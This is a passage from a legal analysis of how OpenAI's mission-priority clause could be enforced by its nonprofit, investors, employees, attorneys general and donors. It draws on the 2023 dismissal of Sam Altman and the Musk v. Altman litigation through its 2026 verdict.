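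But that works only if the manager still had an ordinary duty of loyalty. Investment partnership agreements frequently eliminate the general partner's fiduciary duties, and the risk of investor lawsuits gave OpenAI's lawyers good reason to do the same. A complete waiver would have protected a manager who sacrificed profit, but also one who sacrificed the mission, unless another term imposed a separate contractual duty. The Aestas agreement mentions a right to indemnification under Section 9.2, so its drafters had considered who would pay for legal claims. The public copy omits Sections 6.4 and 9.2.

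The published wording and OpenAI's own statements support a duty on the company somewhat better than a duty on the manager, which depends on terms that nobody outside OpenAI and its investors can check. The protection for managers who sacrifice profit is much more secure than either duty, because the investors accepted in writing that the mission came first and that they might never receive a profit.

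Even if the clause only permitted the company to put the mission before profit, the nonprofit's directors would have had less freedom than it seems. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* relies on this duty to argue that the nonprofit could not give up control of OpenAI. The directors also controlled the company, so they had to decide how to use any permission the operating agreement gave it. If they chose profit over the mission, they could not blame a conflicting duty to investors, because the clause had removed it. They would, however, be breaching their duty to the charity rather than the operating agreement.

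### Can a court decide what benefits humanity?

Almost nothing benefits all of humanity. A model that helps doctors may put translators out of work, and a delay that prevents an attack also keeps a useful product from people who need it. If a judge had to work out which choice did more good, the clause would be close to unenforceable, because contract law requires a promise to be definite enough for a court to tell when someone has broken it.

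A judge can often avoid the problem by asking what the managers were trying to do. In the SpaceX case, the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted a Victorian judge's remark that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Courts infer state of mind from emails, minutes and testimony. If these showed that OpenAI's managers had released a model to meet a revenue target and had ignored a warning from their safety staff, a judge could find that they had put profit first without needing a theory of human welfare.

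Courts have long handled broad charitable purposes in a similar way. A judge asked to enforce a gift for the relief of poverty lets the trustees choose between soup kitchens and job training, and does not try to determine the best way to relieve poverty. But the judge can stop them from spending the money on something unrelated to that purpose.

Asking about the managers' purpose works less well for OpenAI than for most charities, because OpenAI has said since 2019 that it needs billions of dollars to pursue its mission. Its managers could sincerely believe that nearly any profitable product serves the mission by paying for research. The test would catch managers who knew they were neglecting the mission, but not those who had persuaded themselves that making money was the best way to serve it.

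The clause also puts OpenAI's Charter ahead of profit, and the Charter is more specific in places. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A court could hear expert evidence about those odds, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a rival was "value-aligned". The Charter also left the details to case-by-case agreements.

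Vague wording lets managers defend more decisions as serving the mission. That does little harm to a clause that only permits them to put the mission first, but it weakens one that requires them to, because they can present almost any choice as compliance. A rule about what managers may consider is easier to apply. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes one from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, under which the new corporation's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. If the minutes showed that directors had discussed the effect of such a decision on stockholders' returns, a court could find a breach without deciding what was good for humanity.

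## Enforcement by investors, employees and the nonprofit

A court can decide whether managers have broken a mission-priority clause only if someone with standing sues them. The obvious candidates are the charity that controls the company, the investors, and any employees who own part of it.

### The nonprofit as controller

Unlike investors and employees, the charity rarely needs a court to enforce the mission. If the board of OpenAI's nonprofit thought a planned product put profit before the mission, it could order the company to hold the product back and dismiss any executive who refused. Such an order takes effect the same day, while a lawsuit can take years. The board had these powers because the nonprofit owned the manager, OpenAI GP LLC. It would have had them without a priority clause, but the clause made them safer to use.

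The nonprofit could also go to court. If an executive had ignored the board or taken the company's money, the manager could have sued in the company's name. If the nonprofit was itself a member of the company, it could have sued for breach of the operating agreement and asked for damages or an order to stop it.

All of this assumes that the board wants to act. If the directors have put profit first, the charity's claim is against the people who decide whether it sues. OpenAI's structure made a claim against OpenAI GP LLC even less useful, because the nonprofit owned all of that company and would have been collecting damages from itself. A claim against individual directors could have brought in new money, but those directors would have had to vote for it. A later board could sue within the deadline, usually three years in Delaware, but OpenAI's directors elected their own successors, so they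 would normally have chosen the people who decided whether to sue them.

### Investors

Members of an LLC can sue directly over a wrong to themselves, such as the company's failure to pay a distribution it owed them. If the managers have harmed the company, a member has to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and the company receives any damages. Delaware courts tell the two apart by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery.

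An investor could argue that the priority clause is a promise to every member, and sue directly when the managers break it. But putting profit first normally makes investors richer, so the investor would have no loss to claim and would have to ask for a court order against the managers instead of damages. A derivative suit has the same weakness, and Delaware law sets several conditions for bringing one.

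Under section 18-1001 of the Delaware Code, a member may sue derivatively only if the managers have refused to bring the case or would probably refuse. The complaint must describe in detail how the member tried to persuade them, or explain why the member did not try. Under section 18-1002, the plaintiff must own an interest when the suit begins and must normally have owned it at the time of the disputed transaction. Assignees, who hold the financial rights to an interest but have not become members, can also sue.

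Only members of a Delaware LLC and assignees of an interest in it can sue derivatively, meaning on the company's behalf. In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), a creditor of an insolvent LLC tried to do so, as creditors of an insolvent corporation may. The Delaware Supreme Court refused because section 18-1002, which sets this limit, is "clear, unequivocal and exclusive", according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Creditors Have No Right to Derivative Suit in LLC* (2011). The same limit bars a campaigner who cares about the company's mission.

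A campaign group could not easily gain the right to sue by buying an interest in the company. An interest bought after a breach would usually come too late. Buying one earlier would require the company's consent, at least under OpenAI's agreement for Aestas, so the people running the company could keep likely plaintiffs out.

OpenAI's chain of companies was another obstacle. Owning part of Aestas did not make an investor a member of OpenAI Global, a company further down the chain. Buyers in a tender offer were a step further away, because under the Aestas agreement they acquired units in a separate "Management Company". To challenge a decision at OpenAI Global, they would have had to sue through several companies. Delaware courts sometimes allow this for a corporation and its subsidiary, but OpenAI could have cited *Bax* to argue that only OpenAI Global's members and assignees could sue on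 its behalf.

Even investors who could overcome these obstacles would seldom want to sue. An investor with 4 percent of the water-filter company's profits would receive $2 million from the $50 million sale to the kitchen company, but only $200,000 if the company sold cheap filters to villages. Winning a lawsuit to stop the sale would therefore cost the investor $1.8 million. Under section 18-1004, a court can make the company pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees, but that does not replace the lost profit.

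A few investors might sue anyway. A charitable foundation that had invested for the sake of the mission might do so to serve its own charitable purpose. Others might use the clause to protect their returns. If OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft too cheaply, its venture capital investors would have lost money and could have challenged the deal as a betrayal of the mission. But they would have had no reason to challenge a deal that betrayed the mission and made them money.

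Delaware also offers the public benefit LLC, whose members can sue derivatively to enforce the managers' duty to the public benefit if they hold a large enough interest, according to Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 18-1206*. This settles who has standing, but the right still belongs to owners.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, a Microsoft executive acknowledged that the company had at one point contributed 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity and held effective approval rights over major transactions, GeekWire reported. Those rights were more useful than a right to sue because Microsoft could, in principle, have blocked a deal that harmed the mission before anyone signed it. But Microsoft had never refused a request, and it had little reason to block a deal to protect the mission. A January 2023 memo to its board put the target return on its $13 billion investment at $92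 billion, about seven times the amount invested (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company's responsibility was to its own shareholders (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026).

### Employees who own units

Employees who were members had the same right to sue as other members, and often a better reason to do so. Some had joined OpenAI for its mission and were well placed to notice if managers neglected it, but they would have needed documents to prove the neglect in court.

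Under section 18-305 of the Delaware Code, members may demand information for a purpose reasonably related to their interest in the company. They can ask for the operating agreement, so an employee who was a member of Aestas could probably have asked to read the unpublished Section 6.4. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the member can ask the Court of Chancery to order disclosure. But the manager may withhold trade secrets and anything it believes in good faith the company should not disclose. An internal safety report could easily fall into either category. An operating agreement can restrict these rights further.

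Employees who left had fewer rights. Under the Aestas agreement, the company could require them to withdraw as members, which made them assignees with no right to see the books. Once a year they could pay an independent accounting firm to check whether they had received the distributions they were due, but the firm could tell them only yes or no. They had no similar way to check whether the company was following its mission.

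The release that departing employees had to sign covered everything up to their withdrawal. They could still complain about later events, but they had no right to the company's records of them. It is also unclear whether they could bring a derivative suit. Section 18-1002 lets assignees sue, but the Aestas agreement denies them all non-economic rights that it does not specifically grant. The company could also buy out an assignee at any time for fair market value, and a derivative plaintiff who loses their interest during a case usually cannot continue it.

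Current employees could lose more by suing than former employees could. The company could expel a member whose presence it judged in good faith to be materially adverse to its interests, and could then cancel all of that member's units. An employee expelled for suing would have had to convince a court that the company had acted in bad faith. OpenAI first promised not to cancel vested units in May 2024, and it made that promise to former employees. The manager also decided who could sell in each tender offer, so it could exclude an employee who had caused trouble.

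Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Few employees had nearly that much, but many would have had to risk a large part of their wealth to enforce a clause that would bring them no money.

### Why the people a clause is meant to help usually cannot sue

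OpenAI's notice names "all of humanity" as the beneficiary of its mission, but that does not let everyone enforce it. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over a breach. To sue as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider must show that the parties intended to benefit that outsider and that this was a material part of their purpose. Anyone else who benefits is an incidental beneficiary and has no claim. For example, commuters benefit when a town hires a builder to repair a bridge, but they usually cannot sue the builder for finishing late.

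Members of the public have a better argument than the commuters, because the clause exists to benefit humanity. Still, a judge would hesitate to let anyone in the world sue over every product launch, since people disagree about what is good. Under the Delaware Code, an operating agreement gives outsiders only the rights it sets out, so the judge would also look for wording that grants them a right. OpenAI's published notices describe a duty to the mission but give no outsider a right to enforce it.

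Many contracts include a "no third-party beneficiaries" term, which gives rights only to the parties and any listed exceptions. Companies often use one to keep creditors and other outsiders from suing on the contract. In a company with a charitable purpose, the same term also keeps the people the charity exists to help from suing. It is not public whether OpenAI's agreements had such a term.

A term that bars outsiders from enforcing a company's operating agreement could exclude even the charity whose mission the company exists to advance. If the nonprofit owns the company's manager but is not a member of the company, it may count as an outsider. It would then have to act through the manager, which would be little help if its complaint is about the people running the manager.

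### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its power to replace the chief executive. Four of its six members (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. The board wrote in its announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

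Later testimony explained the reasons. Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Toner described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

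The dispute was therefore about whether the board could supervise the company, not about a particular choice between profit and the mission. A priority clause still depends on that supervision, because directors who cannot rely on their chief executive may not find out when profit and the mission conflict.

The dismissal surprised OpenAI's venture capital investors. They had no board seats and apparently no "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named person leaves, according to Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*. By Monday 20 November, some were considering legal action against the board. Most of the venture firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April that valued OpenAI at $29 billion, as reported by Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*. Another tender offer was about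 to value it at $86 billion. At that price, interests that cost $300 million in April would have been worth roughly $890 million, ignoring dilution, so the investors stood to lose a large paper profit as well as their money.

*OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy) quotes two law professors on why suing would be difficult. Venture investors usually have board seats or votes, but OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company. "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor," said Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska said OpenAI's use of an LLC might further insulate the directors. He thought investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because companies have broad latitude to make decisions that backfire.

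That latitude would also have protected the directors of a company without a priority clause. The clause would have mattered most if investors had accused the board of destroying their investment for the sake of the mission, because the directors could have replied that the investors had agreed in writing to put the mission first.

### How the staff and Microsoft changed the outcome

OpenAI's employees had leverage without a legal claim because they could resign. Late on Sunday 19 November, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. By the next day, nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (Fortune, 2023). At the 2026 trial, Nadella acknowledged offering up to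 $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that the staff had a financial interest in Altman's return, because his dismissal had put the sale of their shares at risk. Many may also have admired him or doubted the board's judgement. The letter does not show how much each reason mattered.

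According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI director Toner told the company's executives that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". Both had the same duty to the mission, and the priority clause provided no way to decide which of them was right.

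Sutskever testified that, over the weekend, the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks were brief and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If investors had objected to a merger, the board could have replied that the investors had agreed to put the mission first, but the priority clause could not have made OpenAI's staff work for Anthropic.

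Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI and voted for Altman's return, which he called "a Hail Mary". Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, Luciano-Adams reported. Bret Taylor, who became the chair, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

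### Legal protection without staff or capital

The nonprofit's control of the manager let the board dismiss Altman, and the clause gave the directors an extra defence if investors objected. The board then agreed to his return without a court order, and no investor appears to have sued. His return removed most of the loss that investors would have sued over, so no judge had to decide what the clause meant. The episode is therefore only modest evidence of the clause's legal strength.

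The board could not use the clause to stop employees from leaving. Employees who owned units had accepted that the mission came before their profits, but they had not promised to keep working for OpenAI. California law also makes it hard for employers to stop people from joining a competitor. Similarly, investors had agreed that their investment might return nothing, but this did not oblige them to invest more.

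The clause also did not override Microsoft's other contracts. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, and Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology. A priority clause ranks the mission above the owners' profits, but not above what the company owes a supplier or licensee under a separate agreement. When Nadella was asked about a possible collapse of OpenAI, he said of Microsoft's position in the technology, "It all just doesn't disappear."

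Microsoft's job offer also changed what the mission seemed to require. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus" for the directors and made the employees' threats more credible. If the staff had scattered, the board might have argued that losing them would at least slow work it could not supervise. But if they all moved to Microsoft, much the same work could continue under a company that answered to its shareholders, outside the nonprofit's control. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore reasonably have voted to bring Altman back.

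Public Citizen saw the outcome as a victory for the for-profit side and asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit was still in charge. That is a fair question, though the board may have caused some of its own trouble. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella said the directors did not give him clear answers about why they had dismissed Altman. They might have kept more support if they had explained their decision better, but they would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

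## Enforcement by attorneys general, donors and the public

When Public Citizen doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit was still in charge after Sam Altman returned as CEO, it wrote to California's attorney general. Public Citizen had no power to investigate and no obvious right to sue. Charity law leaves most enforcement to state attorneys general, who supervise the people running a charity and may be able to exercise authority over the charity's company through them. Some states also let donors sue.

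### Why the state enforces charitable purposes

If a trustee misspends a child's inheritance, the child can sue, because a private trust exists for particular people. A charity's beneficiaries are a large and changing group, such as the poor of a city or, in OpenAI's case, everyone. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for protecting them, and American states gave the job to their own attorneys general. Leaving enforcement to attorneys general also spares charities from lawsuits by everyone who dislikes how they spend their money.

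If enforcement depends on one official, that official may be too busy to act. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), some trustees of a California medical college sued to stop their colleagues from turning it into a school of conventional medicine. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's case, gives the California court's reasons. Leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical, and trustees are few and already responsible for the charity. Letting them sue would not expose charities to harassment by the general public.

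The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, because OpenAI is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California. Like most states, both give their attorney general jurisdiction over nonprofit corporations formed or doing business in the state, according to Local News Matters.

An attorney general can investigate a charity, demand its records and sue its directors. A court can then block a transaction, make directors repay what they took from the charity or cost it, remove directors, or appoint new ones. Howard Hughes gave his aircraft company to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware charity, and made himself its only trustee. He died in 1976 without naming a successor. Delaware's attorney general went to court, and in 1984 the Court of Chancery appointed a new board, which sold the aircraft company to General Motors the following year. The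 attorney general had no authority over the aircraft company, but the suit over the charity's leadership changed who decided the company's future.

### From the attorney general to the operating agreement

Not For Private Gain argued that the two attorneys general could exercise authority over OpenAI's company in a similar way, because the directors they supervised also managed the company under an agreement that put the mission first. If the company neglected the mission, the attorneys general could hold the directors responsible for allowing it.

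The official in such a case would sue under charity law and would not need any rights under the operating agreement. The priority clause would still matter, because it takes away the directors' best excuse, which is that they also owe loyalty to the investors. If an attorney general asked a court to stop the three directors of the water charity from selling the filter design for $50 million, directors bound by a priority clause would have no such duty to cite.

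The directors could still argue that the charity's $30 million share would pay for many wells. A court would probably accept this argument if they had honestly compared the wells with the filters, since an attorney general cannot replace the directors' judgement with the state's.

An official who learned of the sale afterwards could insist that the charity spend its $30 million on water, but probably could not get the filter back.

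### Where the indirect route fails

An attorney general first has to show that the directors breached their duty. Not For Private Gain quoted Delaware law under which even a transaction approved by disinterested directors is not binding if it poses "a clear threat" to the charity's purpose or assets. A plan to give up control of OpenAI might meet that test, but a decision to release a model two months early rarely would, because the directors could give plausible reasons for it and experts would disagree. Attorneys general are therefore much better placed to challenge a restructuring than the everyday choices between profit and mission that the clause was meant to govern.

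The route also depends on the board's control of the company, because an official can require directors to use the power they have but cannot give them more. If the water charity chose only one of the filter company's three managers, a court could order that manager to vote against the sale, but the other two would still approve it. OpenAI's nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but no court order would have made the staff stay afterward.

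A nonprofit can also lose some of its control when the company changes its legal form. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that the nonprofit would lose most of its control if it became a shareholder in a public benefit corporation. Shareholders can elect directors and sometimes remove them, but they do not manage the business. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same default duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and might feel bound to make the same choice. The campaigners therefore wanted the new company's charter to give the mission priority.

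Attorneys general also have to know what is happening. Unlike the public, they can demand the operating agreement, including the unpublished Section 6.4, but they need a reason to ask. Some of the most revealing documents about OpenAI's structure came out through Musk's lawsuit, not a state investigation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they included a 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", which Altman shared with Microsoft. OpenAI also testified that after creating its for-profit arm, it had moved all of the employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into that arm.

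Officials also need staff, and Aprill and her colleagues had warned about regulators' depleted budgets. Even a well-staffed attorney general may choose not to sue, and nobody can force one to. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join his lawsuit as a plaintiff, and listed him as a defendant when he did not respond. Musk also asked to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue for the state. Bonta had not answered that request by March 2025, and in April he declined to join the case. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, instead negotiated conditions for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

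### Donors, investors and members of the public

For most of the twentieth century, donors had no more right than strangers to enforce a charitable gift. The second edition (1959) of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law written by judges, lawyers and academics, expressly excluded donors from those who could enforce such gifts. The third edition includes them. The reasoning is that people give more readily when they can expect charities to honour the terms, and that donors can help overstretched officials.

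California had moved in this direction before the new edition. The donor in *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005) had paid for a professorship in heart surgery to support basic research, on terms that would send the money to another medical school if the university broke the conditions. The donor sued, alleging that the university had not appointed someone with the right qualifications. A California appeals court rejected the university's argument that only the attorney general could bring such a case.

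Delaware courts have been less open to lawsuits by donors. They have traditionally left the enforcement of charitable gifts to the attorney general, except when someone has a special interest in the charity. A past gift alone is weak grounds for that exception. In either state, a donor can improve their chances with a written agreement that names the gift's purpose and requires the money to go elsewhere if the charity abandons that purpose.

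Whether a gift creates a trust depends as much on its wording as on which state's law applies. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million for medical research, the gift creates a trust. If the money is for the hospital's general purposes, there is no trust, and the hospital can spend it on anything within its charter.

| | Source of the right to sue | Main obstacle | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
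| Attorney general | Public duty to supervise charities | Information, staff and willingness | The charity |
| Donor | A gift for a specific purpose | Proving the purpose, and in some states standing | The charity, or another one named in the gift |
| Investor | The operating agreement | Putting profit first usually makes the investor richer | The company, in a derivative suit |
| Member of the public | Usually none | No special interest | No one |

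A donor has more reason than an investor to complain that a company has put profit first, because the donor gets none of the profit. But the donor is not a party to the operating agreement, so the donor's claim covers only the gift. Someone who gave to OpenAI's nonprofit could ask a court to protect the gift's purpose but could not sue for breach of Section 6.4.

### The claims in Musk v. Altman

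Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, first in a California state court in February 2024, and then filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August. By November his complaint had grown to 26 claims, and the plaintiffs included his own AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers divided the case so that the dispute over OpenAI's charitable purpose could go to trial first.

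Three claims remained when the jury reached its verdict. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust by using his gifts to build a business for private gain. He accused them and OpenAI's new public benefit corporation of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that fairness requires them to return. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping the breach.

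The money Musk wanted back would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to hand over up to $150 billion. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

His own gifts were far smaller, about $38 million in total. They included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. He gave the money first through a charity called YC.org and then through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at another charity, which owns the money in it. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go.

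### The ruling of March 2025

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop OpenAI from taking steps towards a for-profit structure until the trial. Judges rarely grant one, and Musk had to show that he was likely to win. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called that question "a toss-up" and denied his request in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

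Musk's main difficulty was that he had no gift agreement setting out what his money was for. He relied on emails about shared ideals, which are a poor substitute. In 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit.

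The judge was much more sympathetic to Musk about what would follow if a trust did exist. OpenAI's founding papers stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". She agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion causes serious and irreparable harm, and she offered Musk an early trial on that claim. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, told Local News Matters that the judge saw potential merit in the claim but needed more evidence.

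She also concluded that Musk could sue as a donor over the purpose of his gifts, because courts were increasingly allowing such suits, but that he and Zilis could not sue over alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors. California's self-dealing statute allows suits by the attorney general, the charity itself, a current member, a director, an officer or a relator, and Musk and Zilis were only former members. A donor's right to enforce a gift therefore does not include a general right to sue over the board's conduct.

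### The ruling of January 2026

OpenAI (2025) asked the court to rule without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 15 January 2026. She followed *L.B. Research* and the newer Restatement, under which anyone who creates a charitable trust has a special interest in its purpose.

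OpenAI argued that California's rules about who can sue did not apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. The judge disagreed because OpenAI had its headquarters and main activities in California, gathered its charitable assets there and allegedly broke its duties there. Donors may therefore be able to sue a charity under California law even if it is incorporated in Delaware.

Musk had given up ownership of the money when he put it into donor-advised funds, so OpenAI argued that he had nothing left to protect. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), an appeals court had rejected a donor's complaint about excessive fees on a donor-advised fund. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk was complaining about the charity that finally received his money, and the funds had followed his advice to send it there. She reasoned that a contrary ruling would make a large share of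 charitable trusts harder to enforce.

The parties still disputed whether Musk had created a trust. OpenAI maintained that he had made outright gifts for its general purposes. Musk testified that he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these only described what it already was. The judge did not think this defeated his claim, since a donor can create a trust by giving money for medical research to a hospital that already does such research. She left it to the trial to determine whether Musk had actually attached the conditions.

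She let the claim against Microsoft proceed partly because its executives knew about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and Musk's large gifts. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered by email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". An investor who signs a mission-priority clause also knows that the company has a charitable purpose. That knowledge is harmless by itself, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that the investor knowingly helped the charity's managers abandon the purpose.

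### The trial and the verdict

Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began on 27 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Nine jurors then heard three weeks of testimony. In closing, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce, Michigan Public reported.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether she was right. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes the verdict form. The jurors answered "yes" when asked whether the time limit barred the charitable trust claim, and gave the same answer for unjust enrichment. Following the form's instructions, they then skipped the remaining questions, including whether a trust existed, whether anyone had breached it and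 whether Microsoft had helped. Local News Matters explained that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the main claim.

Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the problem before 5 August 2021. The cutoff for the second was 5 August 2022. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least hidden from him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI argued that he could have sued after it formed its for-profit arm in 2019.

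The evidence on this was mixed. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". In September 2020, eleven months before the first cut-off date, he said publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But nothing suggested that Altman had told him about the asset transfer or the size of the profit cap. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, investors' returns had to pass a figure "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in the rest. The jurors gave no reasons, but the 2020 comment is hard to reconcile with a discovery in 2023.

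The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims as filed too late, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that a written ruling would follow.

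Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he warned of "a precedent to loot charities". Reports from that week do not show that he had filed the appeal. It would be difficult to win because appeals courts rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when. OpenAI could also defend its victory on other grounds, including whether he has standing to sue as a donor.

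### What the case means for mission-priority clauses

The verdict did not address the meaning or force of OpenAI's priority clause. Musk did not sue under an operating agreement, and the jurors did not reach the merits of his claims. If they had, the clause might have helped OpenAI, which could have argued that moving the nonprofit's technology into a company that put the mission first kept that technology in charitable use. Musk could have answered that a profit limit above $250 billion left little for charity.

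Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on standing help future donors more than the verdict helps future defendants. The rulings do not bind other judges, and California's state courts have final authority over California trust law. Still, a donor with a signed gift agreement could now cite them and would avoid the problem that made Musk's case a toss-up.

The time limit for suing is a particular danger for anyone who relies on a mission-priority clause. A company can drift from its mission over several years while the clause stays the same, and a donor reassured by the wording may wait. There is little evidence at the first sign of trouble, but a donor who waits until the evidence is clear may lose the claim, as Musk did.

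Attorneys general have more time to sue. California's has ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, so the verdict against Musk does not prevent the state from raising similar complaints. The state is unlikely to do so while OpenAI keeps to the conditions they negotiated in 2025.

The case also shows the risk of relying on donors. Few people give enough to justify a lawsuit of this size, and those who do may have other interests. Musk had founded a competitor to OpenAI in 2023. In February 2025, while asking the court to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets, he led a group that offered to buy them all for $97.4 billion. OpenAI argued that his conduct should bar his claims even if they were otherwise sound, but the jury never reached that defence. His motives would not have excused a real breach, but they help to explain why charity law favours enforcement by a public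 official, who is supposed to have no stake in the result.

### The November 2026 suit

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have since sued under California's laws against unfair business practices, which do not require them to be donors, owners or officials. They filed the suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

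A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a nonprofit can meet this test by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as that time was not spent preparing the lawsuit. An advocacy group can meet this test more easily than it can show a special interest in someone else's charity.

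But even if the nonprofits won, they would not be enforcing a mission-priority clause. No charity ever controlled Google or Meta, and the claim against OpenAI does not depend on the charity that controlled it. The nonprofits have to persuade a judge that developing the most advanced models is itself an unfair business practice, which is a much larger claim than saying that one company broke a promise about its purpose.

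## How OpenAI's clause was replaced in 2025

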